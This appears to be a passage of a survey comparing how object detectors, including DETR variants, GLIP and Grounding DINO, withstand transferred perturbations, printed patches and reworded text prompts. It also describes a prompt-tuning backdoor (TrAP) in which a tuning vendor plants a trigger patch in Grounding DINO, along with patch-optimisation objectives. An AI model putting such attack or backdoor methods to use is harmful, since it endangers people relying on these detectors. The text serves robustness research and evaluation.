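Two detectors with the same architecture but different weights can react very differently to the same attacked image. Winter and colleagues attacked the YOLOv3 released with TOG, and its AP50 fell from 78.7 to 1.9. The same images lowered the AP50 of MMDetection's YOLOv3 only from 75.8 to 59.5. The MMDetection model isn't robust, though, because the OSFD attack cut its score by 91.3 percent when the attacker had its gradients. Different weights alone can reduce the loss from 98 to 22 percent, so a small loss on a detector that also has a different backbone, head and training recipe is weak evidence of robustness.

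Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect. Winter and colleagues trained MMDetection's YOLOv3 further on clean VOC images, without any defence. Its AP50 under EBAD at $\epsilon=10$ rose from 22.0 to 48.7, while its clean score stayed at 75.8. They credit the closer match between training and test images. But their description suggests that they reused perturbations made for the original weights. If so, fine-tuning also turned a white-box attack into a transfer attack. OSFD lost much less of its effect, with the score rising from 6.6 to 8.3.

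Earlier work also suggests that attacks transfer better between similar detectors. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN, SSD and the one-stage detector GFL, then tested them on nine models. The perturbations worked well on detectors of the same type, and those from the two ResNet-based surrogates worked on most of the nine. The attacks transferred best at about 20 iterations and then began to overfit the surrogate, so further iterations can do more damage to the surrogate but less to other detectors.

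In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the detectors lost between 2 and 6 percent under random noise of size 10. DINO's losses under CAA and EBAD were no larger, at most 4.5 percent. These perturbations may therefore have affected DINO only as random noise would, without their adversarial effect transferring, but Winter and colleagues ran no noise test to check this.

### Perturbations computed on transformers

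If similarity explains the small drops, perturbations from one detection transformer should work well on another. Nazeri and colleagues tested this on four versions of DETR, with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, and on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. They define the transfer rate from surrogate $n$ to victim $m$ as

$$TR_{m,n}=\frac{AP^m_{\text{clean}}-AP^m_{\text{adv}(n)}}{AP^n_{\text{clean}}-AP^n_{\text{adv}(n)}}$$

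The table gives rates for attacks computed on DETR with ResNet-50. Each rate is the number of points the victim loses divided by the number the surrogate loses on the same images.

| Dataset, attack | DETR, ResNet-50 dilated | DETR, ResNet-101 | DETR, ResNet-101 dilated | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FGSM | 96.8% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| COCO, PGD | 109.0% | 106.2% | 109.3% | 54.8% |
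| COCO, C&W | 99.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| KITTI, FGSM | 77.9% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 84.1% |
| KITTI, PGD | 92.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 77.6% |
| KITTI, C&W | 88.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% |

On COCO, a PGD attack made on a surrogate DETR lowered that model's mAP by 32.5 points. The attack transferred to the ResNet-101 version at a rate of 106.2 percent, so that version lost 34.5 points, which left it with about 9.0 mAP. A white-box PGD attack on the ResNet-101 version left it with 8.6. An attacker who has one DETR can therefore do almost as much harm to a second DETR as an attacker who has the second model's weights, even when the second model has a deeper backbone.

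The same images lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by about 18 points. If the model started near 40 mAP, as comparable models do, it lost almost half its accuracy, though Nazeri and colleagues call this limited transfer. On KITTI, where they do report a clean score for Faster R-CNN, the PGD images reduced it from 55.3 to about 29, a 47 percent loss, while DETR lost 88 percent. Transfer rates look higher on KITTI partly because they are calculated from points lost, and Faster R-CNN starts with a higher score there.

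Counting points also changes how the attacks compare. Nazeri and colleagues recommend FGSM for attacks across architectures because of its higher transfer rate on COCO. But FGSM lowered DETR's score by only 12.7 points, so its 66.9 percent transfer rate amounts to a drop of about 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN, half the drop that PGD caused.

These results roughly fit the CAA figures. When the victim and surrogate have the same types of head and backbone, as the DETRs do, the victim loses about as much accuracy as in a white-box attack. Faster R-CNN, which shares only its backbone with the DETR surrogate, lost almost half its accuracy. DETR lost 54.7 percent to CAA, whose surrogates included Faster R-CNN. The Swin Mask R-CNN, which shares only its head with a surrogate, lost 15.8 percent. The attacks and datasets differ, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

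Nazeri and colleagues propose running several detectors together as a defence, since an image made on DETR harms Faster R-CNN less. That would help against an attacker who uses only one surrogate, but an attacker who expects the defence can compute the perturbation on more than one detector at once. CAA did this with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and each lost over 90 percent.

#### A surrogate closer to DINO

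Comparing two surrogates for OSFD is the best available test of whether the attack transfers better to DINO from a more similar detector. Winter and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which have nearly the same head, but gave Mask R-CNN a smaller version of DINO's Swin backbone. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN reduced DINO's accuracy by 15.4 percent, while those made on Mask R-CNN reduced it by 40.2 percent. A good part of DINO's apparent robustness to OSFD therefore came from using surrogates with convolutional backbones.

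Similarity doesn't fully explain these results, however. None of the OSFD surrogates used YOLOX's backbone, yet YOLOX lost between 70 and 84 percent. DINO kept about 54 AP50 even against the Swin surrogate. So, unlike YOLOX, DINO probably has some resistance to perturbations made on other detectors.

AFOG, an attack that Yahn and colleagues tested on twelve large detection transformers, seems unlikely to transfer well to a detector with different weights and preprocessing, because resizing the attacked images can largely undo it even on the model it was made on. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG on DETR with changes of up to 30 and then dropped it from their benchmark. DETR's AP50 fell from 80.3 on clean images to 13.2 on attacked images at the size AFOG produced, but was 66.6 after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

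Attacks can also transfer better from transformers than to them. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, reports success rates of about 74 percent for patches made on Deformable DETR and tried on YOLO detectors, and 16 to 62 percent in the other direction. If only the similarity between detectors mattered, the rates should be similar in both directions. Either Deformable DETR is harder to fool than the YOLO detectors or it is a better surrogate, but the success rates don't show which. The YOLO patches worked even less often on the older Faster R-CNN than on Deformable DETR, with success rates of 4 to 30 percent.

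Winter and colleagues attribute the shortage of attacks built on modern detectors largely to old software. The published code for EBAD, CAA and OSFD runs on early versions of MMDetection that don't include DINO. An attacker who updated that code could use a public DINO as the surrogate. The results from the four DETRs suggest that this would be a far harder test than any perturbation made on YOLOv3.

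## GLIP and Grounding DINO: attacks through the image and through the text

The larger versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO lost less accuracy than any other detector in the transfer test by Nguyen and colleagues. Both also take a text prompt, which an attacker can tamper with as well as the image. Nearly all the evidence for their robustness comes from adversarial images crafted to fool other detectors. Few published attacks target the two models directly, and even fewer target the prompt.

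### Where a perturbation can act

A vision-language detector scores region $i$ for word $j$ with the dot product $s_{ij}=o_i\cdot p_j$. If an attack changes the region vector by $\Delta o_i$ and the word vector by $\Delta p_j$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij}=\Delta o_i\cdot p_j+o_i\cdot\Delta p_j+\Delta o_i\cdot\Delta p_j$$

In a detector with fixed classes, only the first term remains, because no input can change the learned weights that replace $p_j$. In GLIP and Grounding DINO, fusion lets either altered pixels or an altered prompt produce all three terms.

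An attacker who works through the image can damage the region vector in general, for example by disrupting the backbone's features. That should lower the score for whatever word the user types. The attacker can also push the region away from one particular word. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and the attack moves a region 3 units directly away from "person". The score for "person" falls by 3. The score for "human" falls by 3 times the cosine of the angle between the two word vectors, so by 2.4 if the cosine is 0.8, and not at all if the vectors are perpendicular. Whether this kind of perturbation survives a change of prompt depends on how close the new wording is to the old one. (The example ignores fusion, through which the new prompt would change the region vector as well.)

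Grounding DINO uses the text prompt to select its queries, so a pedestrian whose features no longer match the prompt may never get a good query. Faster R-CNN can lose an object in a similar way at the proposal stage.

### Images made on other detectors

The table shows the relative drops, in percent, for GLIP and Grounding DINO in the test on unseen detectors. The size columns use mAP and the four-surrogate set, and the other columns use AP50. An asterisk marks detectors that Nguyen and colleagues don't count as unseen, because a GLIP with a Swin-T backbone was one of the surrogates.

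| Detector | Noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | Small objects | Large objects | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP, Swin-T (A) | 4.1 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 12.2* |
| GLIP, Swin-T (B) | 3.5 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 19.5 | 12.0 | 10.0* |
| GLIP, Swin-T (C) | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 18.8 | 10.1 | 10.2* |
| GLIP, Swin-T (full) | 3.3 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 12.9* |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
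| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Much of the difference between these detectors also appears under random noise. With four surrogates, GLIP lost 10.5 percent using Swin-T and 6.3 percent using Swin-L, in both cases about 3.2 times its loss from noise. The bigger model seems steadier under any disturbance, but no more resistant to adversarial ones in particular. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* also found in 2024 that Grounding DINO copes comparatively well with ordinary image corruptions. The ratio of adversarial loss to noise loss is 4.4 for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 and 4.6 for DETR, so GLIP has some advantage over them beyond its tolerance of noise. But the large RTMDet, which uses no text, has a ratio of 2.6.

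The overall losses were low, but the losses on small objects were much larger. GLIP with Swin-L lost 16.1 percent of its mAP on small objects and 4.3 percent on large ones, which would matter for detecting distant pedestrians.

Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP as the second surrogate increased the loss of all seven vision-language detectors and reduced the loss of all sixteen others. This is good evidence that similarity to the surrogate matters here too, but the seven detectors share both a text input and a Swin backbone, so it's unclear which similarity matters. The loss rose most for the full Swin-T model, from 7.1 to 12.9 percent, probably because that model was the surrogate.

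Attacks generated on a single detector of another type hardly affected GLIP. In the test of surrogate and victim pairs, its mean loss was 4.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent in the white-box case. With adversarial images generated on DETR, the loss was 3.0 percent, no more than with random noise.

#### Which weights the test used

GLIP can detect COCO objects either straight after pretraining or after fine-tuning on COCO. Nguyen and colleagues state that all their models were trained on COCO, but they don't identify the GLIP weights. We can check by working out the clean AP50 from the percentage drops they published. They report AP50 to one decimal place, so each percentage drop should be a multiple of 0.1 divided by the clean score. For Faster R-CNN, a loss of 3.4 points from 58.1 gives the published 5.85 percent. The only clean score between 50 and 80 that reproduces all four published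 AP50 drops is 77.4 for GLIP with Swin-L and 77.6 for Grounding DINO with Swin-B.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report 49.8 mAP for the large model before it had seen any COCO images and 60.8 after fine-tuning. AP50 is usually around 20 points higher than mAP for comparable detectors, so an AP50 of 77.4 fits the fine-tuned model and is far too high for the earlier one. The transfer test therefore measured GLIP on 80 familiar class names. It did not measure how image attacks affect GLIP when it looks for objects outside its training classes, and finding such objects is the main reason to use this kind of detector.

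#### What the GLIP variants suggest

Li, Zhang and colleagues use the letters A to C for successive versions of the small GLIP, though Nguyen and colleagues don't define them. Version A is pretrained on 0.66 million images with boxes and scores regions against words without deep fusion. Version B adds deep fusion, C adds 0.8 million human-annotated grounding examples, and the full model adds four million captioned images.

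Only deep fusion reduced the loss in all three sets of attacked images, from 13.6 to 11.3 percent with four surrogates and by about two points in the other sets. Adding grounding data helped slightly in two sets, and adding captions helped in none. Fusion also reduced the loss from noise, from 4.1 to 3.5 percent, so the ratio of attack loss to noise loss stayed at 3.3. Each version is a single trained model, and another training run could easily shift the results by a point.

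Version A loses 13.6 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101. The later additions account for only about three of the 13 points between Faster R-CNN and the full GLIP, so most of the advantage must come from something version A already has. That could be the Swin backbone, Dynamic Head, the large set of images with boxes or the scoring against words. The test didn't include a Swin-T detector with Dynamic Head, the same pretraining images and an ordinary classifier, which would have isolated the effect of scoring against words.

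### Patches optimised on Grounding DINO and YOLO-World

The best direct test so far used patches. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained a separate patch for each of eleven models, with full access to the weights. They pasted it digitally onto the middle of a person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. Besides Grounding DINO, they attacked YOLO-World, a convolutional detector that also matches regions with text. For these detectors the patch minimises

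$$L=\max_k\ \text{sim}(r_k,t)+0.01\,L_{\text{nps}}+0.01\,L_{\text{tv}}$$

where $r_k$ is the vector of region $k$ and $t$ is the vector for "person". The other two terms favour printable colours and smooth textures. The maximum means that each step works on the region that currently matches "person" best. Once another region overtakes it, the attack turns to that one. For detectors with fixed classes, the confidence for "person" replaces the similarity.

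Even a plain grey patch hides part of the person, so Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a grey square the size of the adversarial patch. The table gives the percentage of those images in which the adversarial patch made the detector fail. The first four columns cover 331 held-out images, each with one person. The last covers 999 street scenes from Waymo's driving data, which the team did not use to train patches.

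| Detector | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

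On the held-out images, the tiny Grounding DINO failed about as often as RT-DETRv2, a detection transformer without a text input. Grounding DINO's small losses under transferred images therefore poorly predicted what an attacker with the weights can do. YOLO-World failed much less often, but matching regions with text can't be the whole reason, because Grounding DINO does that too. Size may also contribute, since YOLO-World is eight times the size of the two other YOLO models.

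The test somewhat favours the text-based detectors. Following common practice, Liang and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.3 for them and 0.5 for the others, so a person whose score falls to 0.4 counts as detected by Grounding DINO but missed by YOLO11s. The comparison also uses only one attack objective. Another might do far more damage, as happened with AlignDETR under AFOG, so YOLO-World's 18.2 percent may not be the worst result that a patch of this size can cause.

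Grounding DINO often fails by drawing a box in the wrong place. On the Waymo images, the base model returned no box in only 1.4 percent of cases and a misplaced one in nearly 39 percent. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because the software that receives it may be unable to detect the error. They link the type of failure to the model's output format. The lower confidence cut-off is another possible explanation, since it lets more weak and misplaced boxes through.

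#### Changing the prompt under a fixed attack

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a patch still works when the user rewords the prompt, using generative vision-language models, which write box coordinates as text. Their patch for PaliGemma 2, trained with the prompt "detect all people", caused failures in 55.2 percent of images. Replacing "people" with "pedestrians" changed this to 57.0 percent, with "humans" to 43.4 percent and with "persons" to 39.2 percent. One rewording reduced failures from 14.3 to 1.6 percent for LFM2.5-VL, while another raised them from 9.2 to 42.7 percent for MiniCPM-V. A patch can evidently still work after the prompt changes, but how well is hard to predict. The test did not include Grounding DINO or YOLO-World.

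An attack on the image encoder alone avoids the problem, because it never uses the prompt. *VEAttack* (2025) tried this on ReCLIP, which finds the object a phrase describes using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A change of at most 2 per pixel, computed in 100 steps, reduced accuracy on one standard test from 48.2 to 27.1 percent. GLIP's backbone also does most of its image processing before any text enters, so a similar attack on it is an obvious experiment. The fusion of image and text in the last layers might restore some of the lost information or spread the damage to the word vectors.

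### Changing the prompt itself

An attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt doesn't need optimisation, since deleting "person" is enough to make a detector ignore people. A subtler attacker would look for harmless-looking wording that lowers the scores for the correct objects. An attacker can't use gradients to change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, so attacks on language models search through candidate strings, guided by gradients with respect to the word vectors. Nobody seems to have published an attack of this kind on GLIP, Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT or YOLO-World.

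Even ordinary rewording of the text prompt lowers detection accuracy considerably. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tested four detectors with several equivalent descriptions of each object, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". It used 30 classes from COCO and 30 from LVIS, which has a much larger vocabulary, and queried each class only on images that contained it. The table gives AP50 with the best and the worst wording for each class, averaged over the classes.

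| Detector | COCO, best | COCO, worst | LVIS, best | LVIS, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 83.8 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 35.0 |
| OWL-ViT | 67.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| OWLv2 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 55.6 | 42.7 |

On LVIS, the wrong synonym or phrasing lowers Grounding DINO's score by almost half from its best, with no change to the image. Comparing the best and worst of several noisy scores somewhat inflates these gaps, and YOLO-World's largest class gap, 73.3 points for "stepladder", comes from five images. But chance can't explain why OWLv2 varies by only about five points on the same images and prompts. Removing the few wordings that two human raters rejected also left the order of the detectors unchanged.

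In one example, OWL-ViT draws the same box around a man at a food truck whether the prompt is "person" or "human", but its confidence is 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a cut-off of 0.10, the detection is therefore lost when the user types "human". The drop in confidence comes entirely from the $o_i\cdot\Delta p_j$ term, because OWL-ViT compares image and text only at the end.

Changing a prompt's wording can also move the boxes. When two prompts both found an object in the COCO images, their boxes overlapped by 99.0 percent on average for OWL-ViT and 99.7 percent for OWLv2, neither of which fuses text into the image features. The overlap was lower for the two detectors that do fuse text, at 95.4 percent for YOLO-World and 91.1 percent for Grounding DINO. The four detectors rank in the same order on LVIS. Fusion seems to give the prompt some influence over where a detector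 places its boxes, which an optimised prompt attack could presumably exploit.

A system can also be sensitive to wording when several regions have nearly equal scores. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) examined a pipeline in which DETR proposes regions and CLIP picks the one that best fits the prompt. The distance between two prompts' text vectors explained only 34 percent of the disagreement over which region to pick. The study attributes the rest mainly to keeping only the highest-scoring region. That is plausible, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two close scores, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it.

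One possible remedy is to run the detector with several wordings and favour the boxes that recur across them. This raised Grounding DINO's average on COCO from 75.2 to 78.2 in Thakur and Singhal's tests, but OWLv2's average on LVIS fell from 71.6 to 69.2. The method needs a full pass of the detector for every wording. Thakur and Singhal didn't try it on attacked images, and an attacker who knew the wordings could optimise one perturbation against all of them.

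### A backdoor in the tuned prompt

Attackers can also plant a weakness in a vision-language detector before anyone uses it. Users often adapt Grounding DINO to their own images by prompt tuning, which learns a small set of extra vectors and leaves the detector's weights unchanged. Raj and Arora consider a user who outsources the tuning to a company. The company returns vectors that work normally until a particular small patch, the trigger, appears on an object.

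The TrAP attack adds learned vectors to every layer of the image encoder and in front of each class name in the text. A small network adjusts the text vectors for each image, so they can change when the trigger is present. Training combines the usual loss on clean images with a loss on images that carry the trigger, for which the attacker supplies false annotations. The attacker learns the trigger's pixels at the same time and shrinks the trigger as training proceeds. The attacker can then make the detector give objects with the trigger a chosen label or fail to detect them.

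Detectors with fixed classes can also carry backdoors, usually through poisoned training data, but they have no text vectors to tamper with. Raj and Arora found that tuning the image and text vectors together gave a considerably stronger attack than tuning either set alone. The tuned detector also scored higher than the original on the user's clean images, so a customer who checked only its accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

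## Patches and physical attacks across detector designs

A patch attack changes only a small area of the image. The attacker can give each pixel in that area any colour, so a limit on the patch's size replaces the limit $\epsilon$ on the change per pixel. The patch is plainly visible, but an attacker can print it on a shirt or stick it to a road sign without touching the camera or its software.

Let $p$ be the patch and $t$ the rotation, scaling and lighting with which the camera sees it. With a mask $m_t$ that is 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

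$$x_{\text{adv}}=(1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot t(p)$$

An attacker usually computes a new whole-image perturbation for each picture. A printed patch has to work in pictures the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimises one patch $p$ over many images and many draws of $t$.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

An early attack of this kind comes from Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. By marking the sign's eight corners in each frame, they could project a shared pattern $\mathcal{T}$ onto every sign, adjusted for the light. They then used 12 of the videos to minimise

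$$\Phi(\mathcal{T})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b}\ \phi_s(b)$$

where $N$ is the number of frames and $\phi_s(b)$ is the "stop sign" score that Faster R-CNN gives to box $b$ in frame $i$. The maximum directs each step at the strongest remaining detection, and the average makes the pattern work at many distances and angles. Large steps stalled the search, so they changed the colours by the smallest possible amount each time, over hundreds or thousands of steps.

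Lu and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN on a single image with a tiny change, but only large, obvious changes worked across videos of a sign, even when they penalised the distance from a normal sign. The patterns also fooled an early version of YOLO without further optimisation.

Later attacks add terms that prepare the patch for printing. Liang and colleagues, who tested patches on people, penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce:

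$$L_{\text{nps}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{c\in C}(p-c)^2$$

Here $p$ is one pixel of the patch $P$, and $C$ is the set of printable colours. During training they also rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and varied its brightness by up to 10 percent. These ranges are narrow for a shirt, which also folds, stretches and turns away from the camera.

### Patches optimised on the victim

A detector can look robust if it is tested only on patches made for other detectors. One of the three image sources that Liang and colleagues used, AdvT-Shirt, contains people in shirts with adversarial patterns designed to fool older detectors. YOLO11s, YOLO26s and the detection transformer RT-DETRv2 found all of these people. Liang and colleagues then added a patch optimised on each detector. Among the images in which a detector could still find the person behind a plain grey square, both YOLO models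 failed on all of them with the optimised patch, and RT-DETRv2 failed on 75.6 percent.

In the same test, neither the transformer nor the convolutional designs were consistently more robust. RT-DETRv2 failed slightly less often than YOLO26s on COCO images (63.0 against 66.1 percent) and slightly more often on PASCAL VOC (53.8 against 50.5 percent). On the Waymo street scenes, it failed about twice as often as YOLO26s but a little less often than YOLO11s. Liang and colleagues did not test any two-stage detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues also optimised their attention-drawing patch on the detectors it attacked, but those were all versions of DETR.

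The confidence cut-off affects these failure rates more than the detector design does. The table gives the percentage of failures on the held-out images.

| Detector | Cut-off 0.1 | Usual cut-off | Highest cut-off tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 (at 0.5) | 83.8 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 (at 0.5) | 67.9 (at 0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 (at 0.5) | 68.6 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 (at 0.3) | 23.1 (at 0.4) |
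| Grounding DINO, tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 (at 0.3) | 81.2 (at 0.4) |
| Grounding DINO, base | 3.6 | 54.9 (at 0.3) | 77.4 (at 0.4) |

At a score cut-off of 0.1, Grounding DINO looks like the most robust detector in the table, but at 0.4 its tiny version fails about as often as YOLO11s. The patch evidently lowers the score of the correct box without removing the box. A user can't just set the cut-off to 0.1, because that would let in many false boxes. The measure doesn't penalise false boxes, since it counts the detector as successful if any reported box fits the person.

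### PADetBench and its 48 detectors

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of designs under physical attack in *PADetBench*. They rendered 23 attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran 48 detectors on the images. For each attack they produced 7,200 images that combine ten kinds of weather, five distances, sixteen camera angles, and several objects and places. Every attack appears in the same scenes, which is nearly impossible to arrange outdoors. Several of the vehicle attacks are camouflage patterns that cover the whole car.

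For PADetBench, Lian and colleagues reused patterns from earlier attacks instead of optimising new ones on each detector. Some of those attacks were designed for other kinds of model. 3D²Fool and POOPatch target networks that estimate depth from a single image, and two of the person attacks come from work on tracking and on recognising people across cameras. Lian and colleagues also describe the models originally attacked as less robust than the detectors in their benchmark. PADetBench is therefore mostly a test of how well attacks transfer, and a detector may do well because it differs from the models that the attackers used.

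#### Recall and precision give different rankings

Lian and colleagues rank detectors mainly by recall, the share of cars found, because an attack that hides cars lowers it. On that basis, they single out the YOLO series, RTMDet and a RetinaNet with an EfficientNet backbone as robust one-stage detectors, and DDQ, a recent relative of DETR, as a robust transformer.

ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern, was among the most damaging attacks on vehicles. Averaged over the published results, recall under ACTIVE was about 75 percent for one-stage detectors, 74 percent for detection transformers and 51 percent for two-stage detectors. The average for detection transformers leaves out two RetinaNets with transformer backbones, which Lian and colleagues count as transformers. One-stage detectors also had the highest average mAP, at 14.1, but two-stage detectors scored slightly higher than detection transformers,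 at 9.6 against about 9. Without the attack, average mAP was between 22 and 25.

The apparent robustness of detection transformers in this benchmark depends heavily on the measure. Under ACTIVE, AP50 fell from 80.9 to 45.7 for DDQ and from 78.0 to 23.6 for DINO, but their recall was still 97.2 and 88.3 percent. Recall ignores false boxes, so a detector that returns many candidates can score well even when the correct box ranks below several wrong ones. This affects two-stage detectors too. Cascade RPN and Cascade R-CNN, two relatives of Faster R-CNN, had nearly the same mAP under ACTIVE (8.3 and 8.8), but their recall was 74.1 and 38.2 percent.

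The next table gives AP50 for selected detectors. In the random-texture column, the car carries random noise instead of an adversarial pattern.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Random texture | ACTIVE | Drop, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 82% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 29.7 | 63% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 51.1 | 34.9 | 59% |
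| RetinaNet | PVT (transformer) | 82.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 57% |
| RetinaNet | PVTv2 (transformer) | 84.5 | 66.6 | 49.4 | 42% |
| RetinaNet | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 | 43% |
| FCOS | ResNeXt-101 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 28% |
| RTMDet, small | CSPNeXt | 87.5 | 71.7 | 62.5 | 29% |
| YOLOX, large | CSPNet | 90.8 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 25% |
| YOLOv8, large | convolutional | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 18% |
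| DETR | ResNet-50 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 92% |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 64.2 | 37.1 | 55% |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 78.0 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 70% |
| DDQ | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 44% |

#### Possible reasons for the ranking

Lian and colleagues suggest that DDQ resists attack because attention captures relations across the whole image. DETR's results are strong evidence against this as a general explanation. Its encoder also attends to the whole image, yet under ACTIVE it had the lowest recall of all 48 detectors, at 23.2 percent, and its AP50 fell almost to zero.

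They attribute the success of the YOLO series and RTMDet to attacks not having kept up with detector design. That is plausible, but it would mean that these detectors do well because they differ from the ones the attacks were originally designed for. An attacker could then remove the advantage by optimising a pattern on these detectors. The patches made for YOLO11s and YOLO26s suggest that this would work.

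Much of the damage also occurs without optimisation. DETR lost 52 points of AP50 to the random texture and 59 to ACTIVE, and DINO lost 43 and 54. These two detectors already fail on a strangely coloured car, so ACTIVE adds little. Optimisation mattered more for Deformable DETR, which lost 19 points to the random texture and 46 to ACTIVE.

The four RetinaNets share a head and differ mainly in their backbones, so they come closest to a controlled comparison. The PVT version lost about the same share of its AP50 as the ResNet-50 version. PVTv2 did better, but so did the convolutional EfficientNet. A transformer backbone alone therefore did not reliably protect the detector against this pattern.

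Longer training may also help. Faster R-CNN kept 4.2 mAP under ACTIVE after the usual 12 passes over the training data. A version trained for 50 passes, with a different feature pyramid (the part that combines features at several resolutions), kept 14.9. The one-stage detectors that did best, RTMDet and the YOLO models, trained for 300 to 500 passes. But DETR trained for 150 passes and did worst, so training length can't be the whole explanation.

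#### People

Attacks on person detection lowered average recall by less than 20 percent, and some patterns made people easier to detect. Lian and colleagues point out that most of these attacks use flat patches that work only under particular conditions, while the stronger vehicle attacks account for the object's three-dimensional shape. Because a patch on the front of a person had so little effect, they covered the person's whole surface with the pattern. The low figures show that old patches work badly on new detectors from many angles. People aren't necessarily hard to hide, though, since Liang and colleagues hid them from most detectors with a patch half as wide as the person's bounding box.

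### Photographed patches and pasted stickers

Two smaller studies compare a detection transformer directly with convolutional detectors. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, ran YOLO11m and RT-DETR-50 on APRICOT, an existing collection of patch photographs. YOLO11m scored 0.15 and 0.12 on two average-precision measures, and RT-DETR-50 scored 0.17 and 0.13. RT-DETR-50 made more "robust detections" than YOLO11m (1,417 against 1,052), but it also misclassified more objects (406 against 123).

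Wang and colleagues see a trade-off in which the transformer keeps finding objects and the convolutional detector is better at avoiding wrong labels. Their counts fit that description, since RT-DETR-50 mislabelled 22 percent of the objects it found and YOLO11m 10 percent, if the two counts cover everything each detector found. But scores on attacked images alone don't measure how much accuracy the patches removed. RT-DETR-50 might have had the same lead of one or two points on the same scenes without patches. The patches came from an existing collection, so the test also didn't measure what a patch made for either detector could do.

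Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, pasted stickers of random size at random positions on 128 COCO images. YOLOv5 then scored 54.8 mAP, DETR 51.2 and Faster R-CNN 49.5. These gaps may reflect differences in the detectors' accuracy on unaltered images.

However, the stickers can't have done much damage. DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone scores 43.5 mAP on the full COCO validation set, so its 51.2 here suggests an easy sample and a weak attack. On a similar sample, the attention-drawing patch reduced the same type of detector to 2.1 mAP. Optimising the pattern on DETR makes far more difference than just placing a foreign object in the picture.

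Zou and colleagues explain that a sticker works by adding a new key to the encoder's attention, which draws queries away from the objects the sticker overlaps. In their example, a sticker that touched no object left the other detections intact, although DETR labelled the sticker itself a person with 96 percent confidence. An optimised patch, by contrast, can hide objects it doesn't overlap.

A patch also removes information by covering part of the image, whatever its pattern. To measure the effect of missing information, Zou and colleagues divided each image into 100 rectangles and blacked out some of them at random. With a fifth of the image hidden, DETR scored 34.2 mAP, YOLOv5 30.4 and Faster R-CNN 29.9. With three fifths hidden, all three scored below 5. DETR may therefore be slightly more robust to missing pixels, but this test does not measure robustness to patterns optimised to cause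 errors.

### Agreement with whole-image perturbations

PADetBench partly reproduces the robustness ranking found with transferred whole-image perturbations. RTMDet and YOLOX again lost much less performance than Faster R-CNN, and DETR's transformer head again gave it no advantage. DETR did worse here than in the earlier test with four surrogates, where it ranked in the middle of the older detectors.

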